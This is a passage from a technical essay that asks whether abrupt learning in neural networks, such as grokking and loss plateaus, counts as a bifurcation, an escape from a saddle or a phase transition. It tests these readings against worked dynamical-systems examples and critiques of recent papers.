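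A model of this kind will also divide a smooth change into states. If a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 1 and a model cuts the rise into five equal states, the values within each state have a standard deviation of only about 0.06, so the five states would fit quite well if the measurement noise were that size. Hu and colleagues describe the learning in their image-classification runs as smooth, yet the fitted model still divides it into a chain of states, with the size of the weights rising at every transition. Their statistics also leave out the embeddings, where the modular-addition network stores its waves, so the statistics could miss some of the gradual progress that excluded loss detects.

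To decide between the two descriptions, one could fit a model with a continuous hidden variable to the same runs and see which predicts new runs better. Saving more checkpoints would also help. Real discrete states should keep their number, with few measurements in between, whereas a steady drift should break into more states as the checkpoints get closer together. (How smooth the change looks will still depend on the scale of the measurement.)

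In a hidden Markov model, a network that has been in a state for 5,000 steps is no more likely to leave it at the next step than one that has just arrived. If a measure predicts how soon the network will leave, the network has a position within the state that the discrete model omits. Barak and colleagues ran a million parity trials and saw no early successes, which is evidence against a single state of this kind. It doesn't rule out a chain of several states, because passing through many of them in turn would also make early successes rare.

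The most direct test would be to move the hidden quantity halfway to its final value and then let training continue normally. If the quantity is continuous, this should shorten the plateau, and a bigger push should shorten it more. If the network instead moves between discrete states, a push should have little lasting effect unless it is large enough to put the network in the next state. Gopalani and Hu's results fit the continuous description better, because weaker attention prolonged the plateau and stronger attention shortened it. However, they kept the attention multiplier on after introducing it, so they changed the training rule as well as the network's current state.

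## What would have to change for a jump to be a bifurcation

If closely spaced checkpoints showed a network's hidden state changing continuously through the plateau and the jump, that would be evidence against a model with a few discrete states, but the jump could still be a bifurcation. When $\beta$ rises slowly past its critical value $\beta_c$ in the pitchfork equation, the new stable states lie at $\pm\sqrt{(\beta-\beta_c)/\alpha}$, so they move away from zero continuously. The system can follow one of them smoothly even though the equilibrium it came from has become unstable. Any system that obeys a differential equation changes continuously, with or without a bifurcation.

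A bifurcation is a change in the equilibria of a rule, so gradual hidden progress alone is not enough to establish whether a jump is a bifurcation. That requires evidence of what happens to the equilibria.

### Steepness depends on the scale, but equilibria do not

A quantity $x$ that grows at the rate $x(1-x)$ from a tiny starting value stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply toward 1. But the logarithm of $x/(1-x)$ grows by exactly 1 per unit of time, so its plot is a straight line. A scale that stretches the middle of a straight line and compresses its ends can also turn it into a jump. A smooth hidden curve under a steep visible one may only mean that a researcher plotted two quantities on different scales.

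The equilibria do not depend on the scale in this way. Let the rule be $dx/dt = f(x)$, and let $y=g(x)$ be a new label for the state, where $g$ is smooth, always increasing and has a smooth inverse. Then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(x)\,f(x).$$

Since $g'(x)$ is never zero, $y$ stands still exactly where $x$ does. Stability is also the same. At an equilibrium $x^*$, a small disturbance grows or shrinks at the rate $f'(x^*)$, and the same calculation for $y$ gives

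$$\frac{g''(x^*)f(x^*) + g'(x^*)f'(x^*)}{g'(x^*)} = f'(x^*),$$

because $f(x^*)=0$. A system with two stable states keeps both of them however one stretches the axis.

But the new label must work for every state. The logarithm of $x/(1-x)$ sends $x=0$ and $x=1$ to minus and plus infinity, so the straight line has no equilibria, although the original system has two. A progress measure is even further from meeting this condition, because it reduces some 200,000 weights to one number. That number can stay constant while the weights change, as the training loss nearly did in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's runs, so a single curve, smooth or not, isn't enough to identify the equilibria of training.

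### Three systems with similar jumps

The next table compares three one-variable systems. Their accuracy curves look very similar around the jump, but only one goes through a bifurcation.

| | Steady drift | Growth from an unstable state | Slow push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for $dx/dt$ | $r$ | $r\,x(1-x)$ | $r+x-x^3$ |
| Parameter $r$ | fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | rises from 0 by 0.001 per unit of time |
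| Starting value of $x$ | 0 | one millionth | −1 |
| Accuracy | $1/(1+e^{13.8-x})$ | $x$ | $1/(1+e^{-5x})$ |
| Accuracy reaches 50% | time 13.8 | time 13.8 | about time 404 |
| Climb from 10% to 90% | 4.4 | 4.4 | about 4 |

The drift and growth systems have the same accuracy at every moment, so nobody could tell them apart using accuracy data from these runs. But the drift system has no equilibrium, while the growth system has an unstable one at zero, which corresponds to the repelling direction of a saddle. If $x$ starts at exactly zero, the growth system stays there.

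In the slow-push system, there are two stable equilibria at first, near $-1$ and $1$, with an unstable one between them. As $r$ rises, the lower stable equilibrium moves up and the unstable one moves down. They meet at $x=-0.577$ when $r$ reaches

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt3} \approx 0.385,$$

and both vanish. Until then $x$ follows the lower equilibrium, and accuracy rises from 0.7% to about 4%. Afterwards only the upper equilibrium is left. The state takes about 20 more units of time to get clear of the place where the lower one was, and then moves quickly toward a value a little above 1.15.

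Three interventions separate the slow push from the other two systems:

| Intervention | Steady drift | Growth from an unstable state | Slow push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze $r$ during the plateau | Same jump | Same jump | No jump if $r$ is still below 0.385 |
| Reverse $r$ after the jump | Accuracy goes back along the same curve | Accuracy goes back along the same curve | Accuracy stays high until $r$ falls below −0.385 |
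| Change the scoring | Plotting $x$ gives a straight line | Plotting $\ln(x/(1-x))$ gives a straight line | The jump may look gentler, but both stable states remain |

Freezing $r$ is the most direct of these tests, but it can miss a bifurcation. If $r$ stops at 0.38, $x$ settles at about −0.63 and never jumps, but if $r$ stops at 0.39, $x$ still jumps about 20 units later, even though the rule is no longer changing. A researcher who froze the settings too late would wrongly conclude that no bifurcation had occurred.

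Reversing $r$ shows that the slow push has hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history. At $r=0$, for example, accuracy is 0.7% on the way up and 99.3% on the way back. But a pitchfork bifurcation of the kind in Yang's equation reverses at the same parameter value where it occurred, so a lack of hysteresis does not rule out a bifurcation.

Changing $r$ from positive to negative in the growth system also produces a bifurcation, because zero becomes stable and 1 becomes unstable. This bifurcation played no part in the original jump, which happened at $r=1$. A bifurcation can explain a jump only if the system passes the critical value shortly before the jump.

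### Escape from a saddle under a fixed rule

Whether a jump in a neural network is a bifurcation depends on which system we mean. In training, the state is the list of weights. If the data, loss function and settings stay the same, so do the update rule and its equilibria. A jump during such a run therefore happens without any change in the equilibria, like the jump in the growth system. A long plateau often means that the weights are passing close to a saddle.

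*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies this movement in networks where multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. For $L$ of 2 or more, setting all weights to zero gives an equilibrium. Weights that start at a small size $\delta$ stay around that size for a time proportional to $1/\delta^{L-2}$. For $L=4$, halving the starting weights makes this stage four times as long, the same scaling as in parity's growth equation. During this stage, the weights turn toward a particular direction while the output stays close to zero, as in *Awakening of the Buddha*.

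Kumar and Haupt prove that something similar happens at later saddles, where some neurons are active and others have no incoming or outgoing weights. A run that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time while the small weights settle into a direction. In experiments, the run then left the saddle and approached another one with more active neurons, so the loss alternated between plateaus and sharp drops. Kumar and Haupt did not prove this later behavior, and proving that training in deep networks goes from saddle to saddle throughout remains an open problem.

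Their training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit, changes the system between one drop in the loss and the next. It trains a small network until the loss stops falling, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. The new neuron opens a direction in which the loss can fall, so the state where the small network had settled becomes a saddle of the larger one. In ordinary training, by contrast, the inactive neurons are present from the start, so the saddle already exists.

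### Two neurons whose paths fork

The word "bifurcation" sometimes refers only to a fork in the training path. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, which studies a network small enough for them to find all the relevant equilibria. The teacher network adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and form an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees. The student network has the same form and is trained with exact gradients, averaged over all Gaussian inputs.

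Both student neurons start with small weights and first turn toward the bisector, the direction halfway between the two teacher neurons. They grow along it together and approach a saddle at which they are identical. Then each moves toward a different teacher neuron.

The paths fork, but the equilibria stay where they are. Li and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which both student neurons have nonzero weights is either a perfect match with the teacher or a saddle. Almost every starting point leads to a perfect match. Near the saddle, the difference between the student neurons within the teacher's plane grows at the rate

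$$\mu = \frac{2\sin(\alpha/2)}{\pi\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the length of each student's weight vector at the saddle. Differences that point out of this plane grow half as fast. For a teacher angle of 90 degrees, $\rho$ is about 0.76 and $\mu$ about 0.6, so the difference grows tenfold every 3.9 units of time. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller, with the overall size of the weights unchanged, delays the separation by about 11.6 units.

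In their simulations, the time needed to separate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the time from separation to the final solution hardly changed. Similarly, a smaller starting value in the growth system lengthens only the plateau.

Varying the task produces a true bifurcation in the same model. While the student's weights are small, training mainly lowers the correlation loss, which decreases as the student agrees more with the teacher and doesn't depend on overlap between the student neurons. Among weight vectors of length 1, the bisector minimizes this loss for teacher angles $\alpha$ up to about 127.5 degrees, the solution of $\tan(\alpha/2)=\pi-\alpha/2$. Beyond that angle, the bisector is no longer even a local minimum. This is a bifurcation because an equilibrium changes stability as $\alpha$ passes a critical value. The teacher's angle is fixed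 during a run, however, so one would find this bifurcation by comparing different teachers, not by watching one student learn.

### Schedules, optimizer memory and slow weights

The argument from a fixed rule fails if the settings change during training. In the example with two valleys, the valley floors lose their stability when the learning rate passes 1, so a schedule that raises it from 0.5 to 1.1 causes a bifurcation within a single run. In general, gradient descent becomes unstable at a minimum when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2.

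Even this crossing does not always make the loss diverge. In a small transformer that Farid trained, the loss did not diverge even though several curvatures stayed 5 to 14% above the limit. The curvature along the optimizer's step was at the limit. A researcher who claims that a schedule caused a jump should therefore show which equilibrium lost its stability and that the weights were near it.

Learning-rate schedules cannot explain the jumps in Singh and colleagues' induction circuit or Gopalani and Hu's transformer, which trained at a constant rate. They might contribute to the jumps in Olsson and colleagues' small models.

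Optimizer memory is less of a problem. If Adam's running averages are counted as part of the state, the update rule again depends only on the present state, except for a correction that uses the step number. With the common decay setting of 0.999 for squared gradients, this correction gradually comes within 1% of its final value after about 4,600 steps, so it is unlikely to explain a jump much later in training. Random batches make individual steps unpredictable, but the distribution of steps from any given state stays the same if the data and batch size do.

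The most serious exception is a run in which slow weights act as parameters for fast ones. For example, let $c$ be the strength of a general circuit that forms slowly and $m$ the strength of a memorized table that adjusts quickly. A deliberately simple rule for the table is

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m\,(1-c-m) - \lambda m,$$

where $1-c-m$ is the part of the training data that neither has explained yet, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $c$ fixed below 0.9, the table has a stable equilibrium at $m=0.9-c$ and an unstable one at $m=0$. The two meet at $c=0.9$ and exchange stability, which mathematicians call a transcritical bifurcation. If $c$ rises slowly from 0 to 1, the table goes through this bifurcation during an ordinary run, even when $c$ and $m$ together obey a rule that never changes.

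This makes the slow-weight view legitimate, but $m$ does not jump in the example. It falls almost linearly as $c$ rises, until it is nearly zero. A bifurcation can therefore be gradual, and a jump can also occur without one. To apply this view to grokking, one could freeze the weights of the wave circuit at several stages of training and let the rest of the network settle. If the memorized part kept a stable nonzero strength up to some stage and lost it after that, the fast weights would have a bifurcation. The abruptness would still need explaining, perhaps by the feedback that Nanda and colleagues suggest between the growth of the waves and the decay of the table.

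### The trained network as a dynamical system

Weights always act as parameters when the network runs, because they do not change while it processes an input. Farid points out that each optimizer step changes the network's rule only by an amount proportional to the learning rate. Training can therefore take the running network through a true bifurcation by changing the weights gradually.

This applies most naturally to recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and can run indefinitely. Their state is the activity of their neurons, and their attractors are the activity patterns they settle into.

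*Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network of 81 neurons that stores patterns as attractors. The network received six random patterns in turn, for 12 time units each, and the sequence repeated until time 6,000. Hebbian learning strengthened the connections between neurons that were active together. The weights started close to zero so that the network began with no memories.

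While the patterns keep changing, the weights keep oscillating slightly with the 72-unit period of the training sequence and cannot settle. Essex and colleagues therefore froze the weights from different stages of learning, switched off the input and looked for the attractors of the resulting network. The stage of learning served as the control parameter, although within the learning process it is simply time.

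They found that memories formed and disappeared through bifurcations as the weights gradually changed. The same bifurcations caused abrupt forgetting both when the network learned a single set of patterns and when it switched to a new set, two situations that researchers usually treat as separate. They identified the attractors on both sides of the change, which is much stronger evidence of a bifurcation than a jump in a score.

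*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) explains how a bifurcation in the running network can speed up learning. Near a bifurcation, disturbances in the activity die out slowly, so the effects of a small change in the weights add up over time. Suppose such a change pushes the activity by one unit at every step. The total effect levels off at 2 if half of each disturbance survives to the next step, but reaches 25 after 25 steps if all of it survives. This buildup makes the gradient large in one direction, and training moves the network quickly along it.

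In one experiment, a recurrent network learned to reproduce the activity of a teacher network, and a pitchfork bifurcation in its activity coincided with a sharp drop in the loss. The theory predicts that the parts of a task that need the activity to change in the amplified direction should improve together, while others may stall or get worse. In a network that had to learn both a fixed point and a cycle, the theory correctly predicted whether the main losses would rise or fall near isolated bifurcations.

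They measure the amplification without finding the equilibria, which makes the method practical for large networks. But they warn that a peak in this measure doesn't necessarily mark an exact bifurcation. Slow activity can produce a similar peak, and a network's activity can become slow without any equilibrium appearing or vanishing.

### Abrupt learning near a ghost

The ghost of a vanished pair of equilibria is a case of exactly this kind. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, use it to explain abrupt learning in recurrent networks that must wait before they respond. The output should be 0 until time $T$ and 1 from then until $2T$. Their simplest model has one activity variable, $\kappa$, and one trainable weight, $r$:

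$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = r+\kappa^2, \qquad \kappa(0)=0.$$

The saddle-node bifurcation is at $r=0$. For positive $r$, dividing by the right-hand side and integrating gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt r}\arctan\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt r} = t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa(t)=\sqrt r\,\tan(\sqrt r\,t).$$

The tangent becomes infinite when its argument reaches $\pi/2$, so $\kappa$ escapes at time

$$t^* = \frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}.$$

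This is half the time it takes to cross the whole slow region, because $\kappa$ starts in the middle. In the limiting case that Dinc and colleagues solve, the output switches from 0 to 1 when $\kappa$ escapes. Setting $t^*=T$ gives the correct weight, $r^*=\pi^2/(4T^2)$. For a delay of 100, $r^*$ is about 0.00025, which is close to the bifurcation but on the side without equilibria.

The loss is the length of time during which the output is wrong. Dinc and colleagues derive

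$$L(r)=\left|\,T-\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt r}\,\right| \quad\text{for } r\ge \frac{r^*}{4},$$

and $L=T$ for smaller $r$, where the output never switches on within the task. Above $r^*$, the slope of the loss is $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$. It gets steeper as $r$ falls, so learning accelerates. With small steps, $r^{5/2}$ decreases at a constant rate. The table follows one run from $r=10r^*$ with a target delay of 100.

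| Share of training time | $r$ divided by $r^*$ | Delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 32 | 68 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 36 | 64 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 99% | 1.8 | 75 | 25 |
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The loss at 99% of the training time is still half of what it was at 90%. Yet $r$ stays positive throughout, and the network never goes through the bifurcation. Dinc and colleagues saw this sudden drop around epoch 1,500 with a learning rate of $10^{-10}$, followed by oscillation around the target. The loss changes so steeply near the solution because a critical point lies just beyond it, but training does not have to cross that point.

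Crossing it is harmful in this task. At the solution, the slope of the loss is $2T^3/\pi^2$, so a single step can push $r$ below $r^*/4$ if the learning rate is at least

$$\alpha^* = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^5}.$$

The output then stays at 0 for the whole task, and small changes in $r$ make no difference, so the gradient is zero. If the learning rate is about a third higher still, one step from the solution takes $r$ below zero and through the bifurcation. Doubling the delay lowers the critical learning rate by a factor of 32.

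Dinc and colleagues saw similar behavior in recurrent networks of 100 neurons, whose connections they restricted so that one variable was enough to describe the activity. In a successful run, the loss fell sharply as a ghost formed. The researchers looked for equilibria after every epoch and found exactly one each time. With a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation did occur, and the network stopped learning. Of 100 networks trained at one such rate, 48 were stuck at the end. The stuck networks could learn again after the researchers made their outputs less confident, which restored a small gradient.

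A harder task did produce a bifurcation along with a sudden improvement. The network saw one of two cues, had to remember it during a delay, and then give the matching response. During the first sharp drop in the loss, a bifurcation in the network's activity created two attractors, one for each response. The network could now tell the cues apart, but it answered too early. During the second drop, two ghosts formed, one for each cue, and delayed the response. A network with unrestricted connections also gained two new equilibria during its early loss drops and a ghost later.

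The clearest positive case comes from Dinc and colleagues, who connected a particular loss drop to the appearance of particular attractors. This is a bifurcation of the network's activity, with the weights as parameters. The weights may have followed a fixed training rule throughout, so a drop that is a bifurcation of the activity can still be ordinary motion in the training dynamics.

### The pitchfork in a probe

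Yang places the bifurcation in a third system, the clustering model attached to the network. This probe describes the network's internal activity with ten bell-shaped clusters that share one width. Its precision $\beta$ is the inverse of the clusters' variance. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the activity in any direction, the state in which all clusters have the same center becomes unstable when $\beta$ exceeds

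$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Training raises the probe's precision $\beta$ and spreads out the network's activity, which lowers $\beta_c$. Yang proves that the two must cross if $\beta$ starts below $\beta_c$ and eventually stays above it. This is essentially because $\beta - \beta_c$ changes continuously, so it can't go from negative to positive without passing zero.

Yang deliberately set the probe's starting precision low, at about 0.08. If it had been high enough, the probe would have started beyond its critical point and no crossing would have occurred. The network would have trained identically, because the probe sends nothing back to it. In an image network, the same kind of probe did start beyond its critical point, because the internal activity was already spread out enough at random initialization.

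The timing also counts against treating the crossing as the cause of grokking. The crossing came between steps 34 and 60 in all 15 runs on modular addition, including three without weight decay that did not grok. At modulus 97, changing the weight decay left the crossing near step 37, but lowering it from 1 to 0.1 raised the average time to grokking from 8,900 steps to about 147,000. The ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ ended up higher in the runs that failed to grok than in those that grokked.

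Yang explains the delay by describing the plateau as a saddle that the network leaves only when weight decay drives it away. But the equilibrium that became unstable is the probe's, not the network's. By step 100, $\beta$ was about 20 times $\beta_c$, so the probe's undivided state was already far past its stability limit. The theory does not explain why an instability in the probe would leave the network on the plateau for another 8,800 steps. Yang presents the power law relating delay to weight decay (exponent −1.23) as an empirical finding for this setup, not a prediction of the bifurcation theory.

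The crossing is a pitchfork bifurcation in the probe and may be a useful sign that the network's activity has begun to spread out, but it does not make grokking a bifurcation of training.

Weight decay would be a better parameter to vary when looking for a bifurcation. In the linear models of *To Grok Grokking*, the training examples leave part of the weights unconstrained. Without weight decay, once the model has fitted the examples, every value of that part is an equilibrium. With any positive weight decay, there is only one equilibrium. The set of equilibria therefore changes at exactly zero weight decay, and the grokking delay grows without limit as weight decay approaches zero from above.

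Yang's transformers also took longer to grok as weight decay got weaker, but we can't tell from this what their equilibria are. Yang stopped the runs without weight decay after 50,000 steps, whereas runs with a weight decay of 0.2 needed 88,000 on average to grok. The runs without weight decay may have been unable to generalize, or they may have needed more time.

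## Tests for a phase transition in grokking

Physicists usually test for a phase transition by fixing the temperature, waiting for the material to reach equilibrium, measuring it, and repeating this at other temperatures. The equivalent test for grokking is to train many networks on different shares of the data, or with different amounts of weight decay, and compare their final states. This tests how the outcome depends on a setting instead of what happens during one run, so it should directly show a change in the equilibria.

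Not everyone who calls grokking a phase transition has this comparison in mind. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, solved models in which the control parameter is training time itself. In the simplest one, a classifier has a single trainable number $b$, the boundary between two classes, which approaches its final value exponentially. The test error is

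$$E = \tfrac12\big(1-e^{\varepsilon-b}\big)\ \text{ for } b>\varepsilon, \qquad E=0\ \text{ for } 0\le b\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ marks the edge of the gap between the classes. If $b$ starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 with a time constant of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the error falls from 30% to 12% after one unit of time and 2% after two. It reaches exactly zero at time 2.3. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order phase transition because the error curve has a kink there. But $b$ has one equilibrium and approaches it smoothly throughout, so this is a threshold crossing.

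### First-order transitions, continuous transitions and crossovers

An order parameter is a measured quantity that is low in one phase and high in the other. At a first-order transition, it jumps between two values, as density does when water boils. At a continuous (or second-order) transition, it starts to rise from zero at a critical setting, without a jump, as magnetization does when iron cools. In a smooth crossover, it may change quickly, but without a jump or a kink.

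The slow-push system, $dx/dt = r+x-x^3$, illustrates how these terms relate to bifurcations. It has two stable states between its bifurcations at $r=-0.385$ and $r=0.385$, and they are equally deep at $r=0$. If weak noise acts on the system for long enough, it spends most of its time in the deeper state, so its typical state switches at $r=0$. This switch corresponds to a first-order transition, but no equilibrium appears or vanishes at $r=0$. A continuous transition typically corresponds to a pitchfork bifurcation, and a crossover needs no bifurcation because a single stable state can simply move.

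Only an infinitely large system has a perfectly sharp transition. Suppose two states differ in depth by 0.01 per unit of size, and the odds favoring the deeper state are exp(0.01 × size). The deeper state is then 2.7 times as likely at size 100 and about 22,000 times as likely at size 1,000. The transition therefore gets sharper as the system grows, whereas a crossover stays rounded at any size. Telling them apart requires comparing systems of several sizes.

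### The modulus as system size

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on modular addition in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, with the modulus $p$ as the size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Every run used the same two-layer transformer of width 128, with a weight decay of 1 and at most 40,000 training steps.

Their order parameter describes the network's internal activity on sums it had not seen. They computed how the variation in that activity divides among directions and compared the five strongest with the rest:

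$$m = \ln\frac{\text{share of the top five directions}}{\text{share of all the others}}.$$

The value of $m$ is 0 if the top five directions hold half the variation, 2.2 if they hold 90% and 4.6 if they hold 99%. Each run's $m$ is the average over its last 40 measurements. Counting the top three directions instead of five led to the same conclusions, but counting ten weakened them.

The first sweep covered 13 moduli and 10 training shares, with 50 random seeds for each combination, or 6,500 runs for addition alone. A second, more detailed sweep of 3,300 runs covered the region where $m$ changed fastest.

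| | Broad sweep | Close-up sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Moduli | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 15% to 80% | 11, from 36% to 46% |
| Estimated boundary | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference against a crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest $U$, extrapolated to infinite size | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The boundary comes from a quantity that physicists call the Binder cumulant:

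$$U = 1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2},$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. If all seeds give the same nonzero $m$, then $U$ is 2/3. If the values of $m$ form a bell curve, $U$ depends only on the ratio of their mean to their spread. At a continuous transition, the fluctuations have the same shape at every size, so the curves of $U$ for different sizes should all cross at one setting. The curves for different moduli did cross near a common training share, and the crossing point did not drift significantly with size.

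Bi and colleagues then measured how much $m$ varies between seeds. This variation peaks near the boundary. At a true transition, the peak should keep growing with size as a power law, whereas in a crossover it should level off. They fitted both a power law and a saturating curve, $a(1-e^{-bp})$, to the peaks and compared the fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). Both curves have two parameters, so AIC's penalty for extra parameters doesn't affect the comparison. The power law fit better, with AIC differences of 11.4 and 16.8. If each modulus contributes one point, the saturating curve's squared errors were about 2.4 and 16 times as large as the power law's, respectively. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the broad sweep.

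They leave the order of the transition open. In the close-up sweep, $U$ became negative at the two largest moduli, which can happen at a first-order transition. If a fraction $q$ of the seeds has a high $m$ and the rest have $m$ near zero, $U$ is $1-1/(3q)$, so a value of −0.67 would mean that one seed in five has a high $m$. But the values of $m$ formed a single cluster, whereas a first-order transition should produce two.

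### How much the size test can carry

The case against a crossover depends on the curve chosen to represent it. The saturating curve bends downward from the start, so it can never rise faster than in proportion to $p$. If the peak grew faster than that between moduli 53 and 397 and leveled off later, the comparison would favor the power law even though the change was a crossover. Bi and colleagues say they tested only one simple alternative.

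The crossings are also less precise than they look. In the broad sweep, the training shares tested near the boundary are at least 0.05 apart, which is about the spread of the crossings themselves, so part of the later narrowing may come from the finer grid. The summary includes only the main group of crossings. $U$ also depends on where $m$ is zero, and because $m$ is the logarithm of a ratio, its zero point depends on the choice of five directions. Bi and colleagues treat $m$ as always positive, but the formula makes it negative whenever the top five directions hold less than half the variation.

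Using the modulus as the size variable is a bigger problem. A larger magnet has more atoms obeying the same local rules, but a larger modulus gives the network more possible answers and many more examples while its width and number of training steps stay fixed. With 40% of the table used for training and batches of 512, 40,000 steps are over 10,000 passes through the data at modulus 53 but only about 325 at modulus 397. Some runs at large moduli may therefore have stopped before settling, and the variation between seeds could partly reflect which runs had grokked by then.

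A small study illustrates how a limit on training time can create an apparent boundary. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) trained networks on sums modulo 113 for at most 40,000 epochs, using 16 networks for each amount of training data. None grokked with 25% of the sums, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. But the 11 successes at 30% settled above 99% test accuracy only after epoch 30,000. With a limit of 30,000 epochs, none of the networks at 30% would have counted as successes, and the apparent boundary would have been higher. Opus and Lu also used a different random selection of sums for each percentage, so they cannot separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of which sums were selected.

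The study's main test compared the weights of independently trained networks, using a statistic from the physics of disordered magnets. The test was inconclusive because the procedure for matching neurons between two networks also changed what the networks computed.

### Escape from a prepared trap

Ersoy and Wiesner avoid the problem of choosing a size by working with a network whose equilibria they can calculate. It has three layers of weights and no nonlinearity, and its task has two features of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. Let $\lambda$ be how strongly the network has learned a feature of strength $s$, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty on large weights. Apart from $\lambda=0$, the equilibria satisfy

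$$\lambda - s + \beta\,\lambda^{-1/3} = 0.$$

For small $\beta$ there are two solutions. The larger is stable, and the smaller is the top of the barrier between the larger one and $\lambda=0$. The two merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation at $\beta = 3(s/4)^{4/3}$, which is about 0.35 for the weaker feature and 0.41 for the stronger. In simulations, the changes occurred at 0.36 and 0.42. The unlearned state, $\lambda=0$, is stable at every positive $\beta$.

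To trap the network, Ersoy and Wiesner trained it at $\beta=0.361$, where it cannot retain the weaker feature, and then lowered $\beta$ to 0.32. The solution with both features existed again, but the network took the 5,500 epochs mentioned earlier to reach it, compared with about 10 from random starting weights. When they instead raised $\beta$ far enough to erase both features before lowering it, the network took more than 7,000 epochs to recover one feature and more than 10,000 to recover both.

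The bifurcation explains how the network became trapped. The better solution did not exist at high $\beta$, and when $\beta$ fell, it reappeared together with a barrier. But $\beta$ stayed at 0.32 during the long wait and no equilibrium changed, so the escape itself was a basin crossing.

The theory of noise-driven escape predicts the waiting time $\tau$:

$$\ln\tau = \ln\tau_0 + C\,\frac{B}{\eta},$$

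where $B$ is the batch size, $\eta$ the learning rate and $C$ a constant proportional to the barrier's height. Five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, fell close to this line ($R^2=0.991$). Ersoy and Wiesner kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test the dependence on $B$.

Their equations do not entirely fit their account of the escape, in which the network moves to the state with the lowest loss. At $\beta=0.32$, the weaker feature contributes 0.320 to the loss, penalty included, if the network has not learned it and 0.340 if it has. The trap, in which the feature is unlearned, would then have the lower loss, and noise should carry the network back into it more easily than out. The two states have equal loss only at a $\beta$ of about 0.295. The measured waiting times are still evidence of escape over a barrier, but the calculated loss landscape needs correcting.

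### Does ordinary grokking start in a trap?

Ersoy and Wiesner also trained a trapped network on only 25 examples. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell abruptly toward it, much as in grokking. However, they had again put the network in the poorer state beforehand, whereas ordinary grokking starts from random weights.

Two facts count against the same explanation for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' main run had no batch noise, so a memorizing network in the basin of a stable solution would have stayed there permanently. The excluded loss also rose for thousands of epochs before the jump, whereas a network that needs a random fluctuation to cross a barrier makes no lasting progress until it crosses.

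The effect of weight decay points the same way. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, a stronger penalty raises the barrier and lengthens the wait. In Yang's transformers, a stronger weight decay shortened the delay. Opus and Lu quote a fit from Kataria's 384 configurations in which doubling the weight decay shortens the time to grokking by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the learning rate shortens it by about 1.4. Escape over a barrier would make the time depend exponentially on the inverse of the learning rate, which is a much stronger dependence when the learning rate is small. (The fit accounts for only 73% of the variation.)

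Noise-driven escape is therefore a real way to get a delayed jump, but probably not how the standard modular-addition networks grok.

### A derived first-order transition

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition mathematically. They studied gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. The result then no longer depends on training time, and the control parameters are the noise, the amount of data and the width. Their order parameter measures how strongly a single neuron's weights match a feature of the task, such as one of the waves in modular addition.

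When the noise is strong, every neuron's match fluctuates around zero. As the noise decreases, a second value far from zero becomes equally likely, and some neurons switch to it. Rubin and colleagues compare these neurons to droplets forming in vapor. Each neuron that switches reduces the error that favored switching, just as each droplet lowers the pressure that made droplets form. This produces a mixed phase, in which both kinds of neuron coexist over a range of noise levels.

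For modulus 401, they calculate that the mixed phase extends from a noise variance of about 0.227 down to 0.175, and that the remaining error shrinks by about 30% over this range. Each neuron's match has two well-separated preferred values, but the average output of the network changes continuously, with kinks where the mixed phase begins and ends. In simulations of a second task, learning a cubic function, the transition became sharper near the expected noise level as they enlarged the network, the inputs and the dataset together. This size comparison is better controlled than changing only the modulus, because the theory specifies how the other quantities must grow.

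However, their calculation for modular addition uses every possible sum as training data, so there are no unseen sums on which performance could lag. They acknowledge that their approximation removes the gap between training and test performance. They derive an abrupt change in the features that networks settle on as the noise varies. Their theory does not include the long delay within a single run that gave grokking its name.

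### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for the barrier that a first-order transition would imply and did not find one. They trained a one-layer transformer on half of the table at modulus 67. They then estimated the entropy of each combination of training loss and test accuracy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces that combination. Their sampling method pushes the network away from combinations it has already visited, so it also reaches rare ones.

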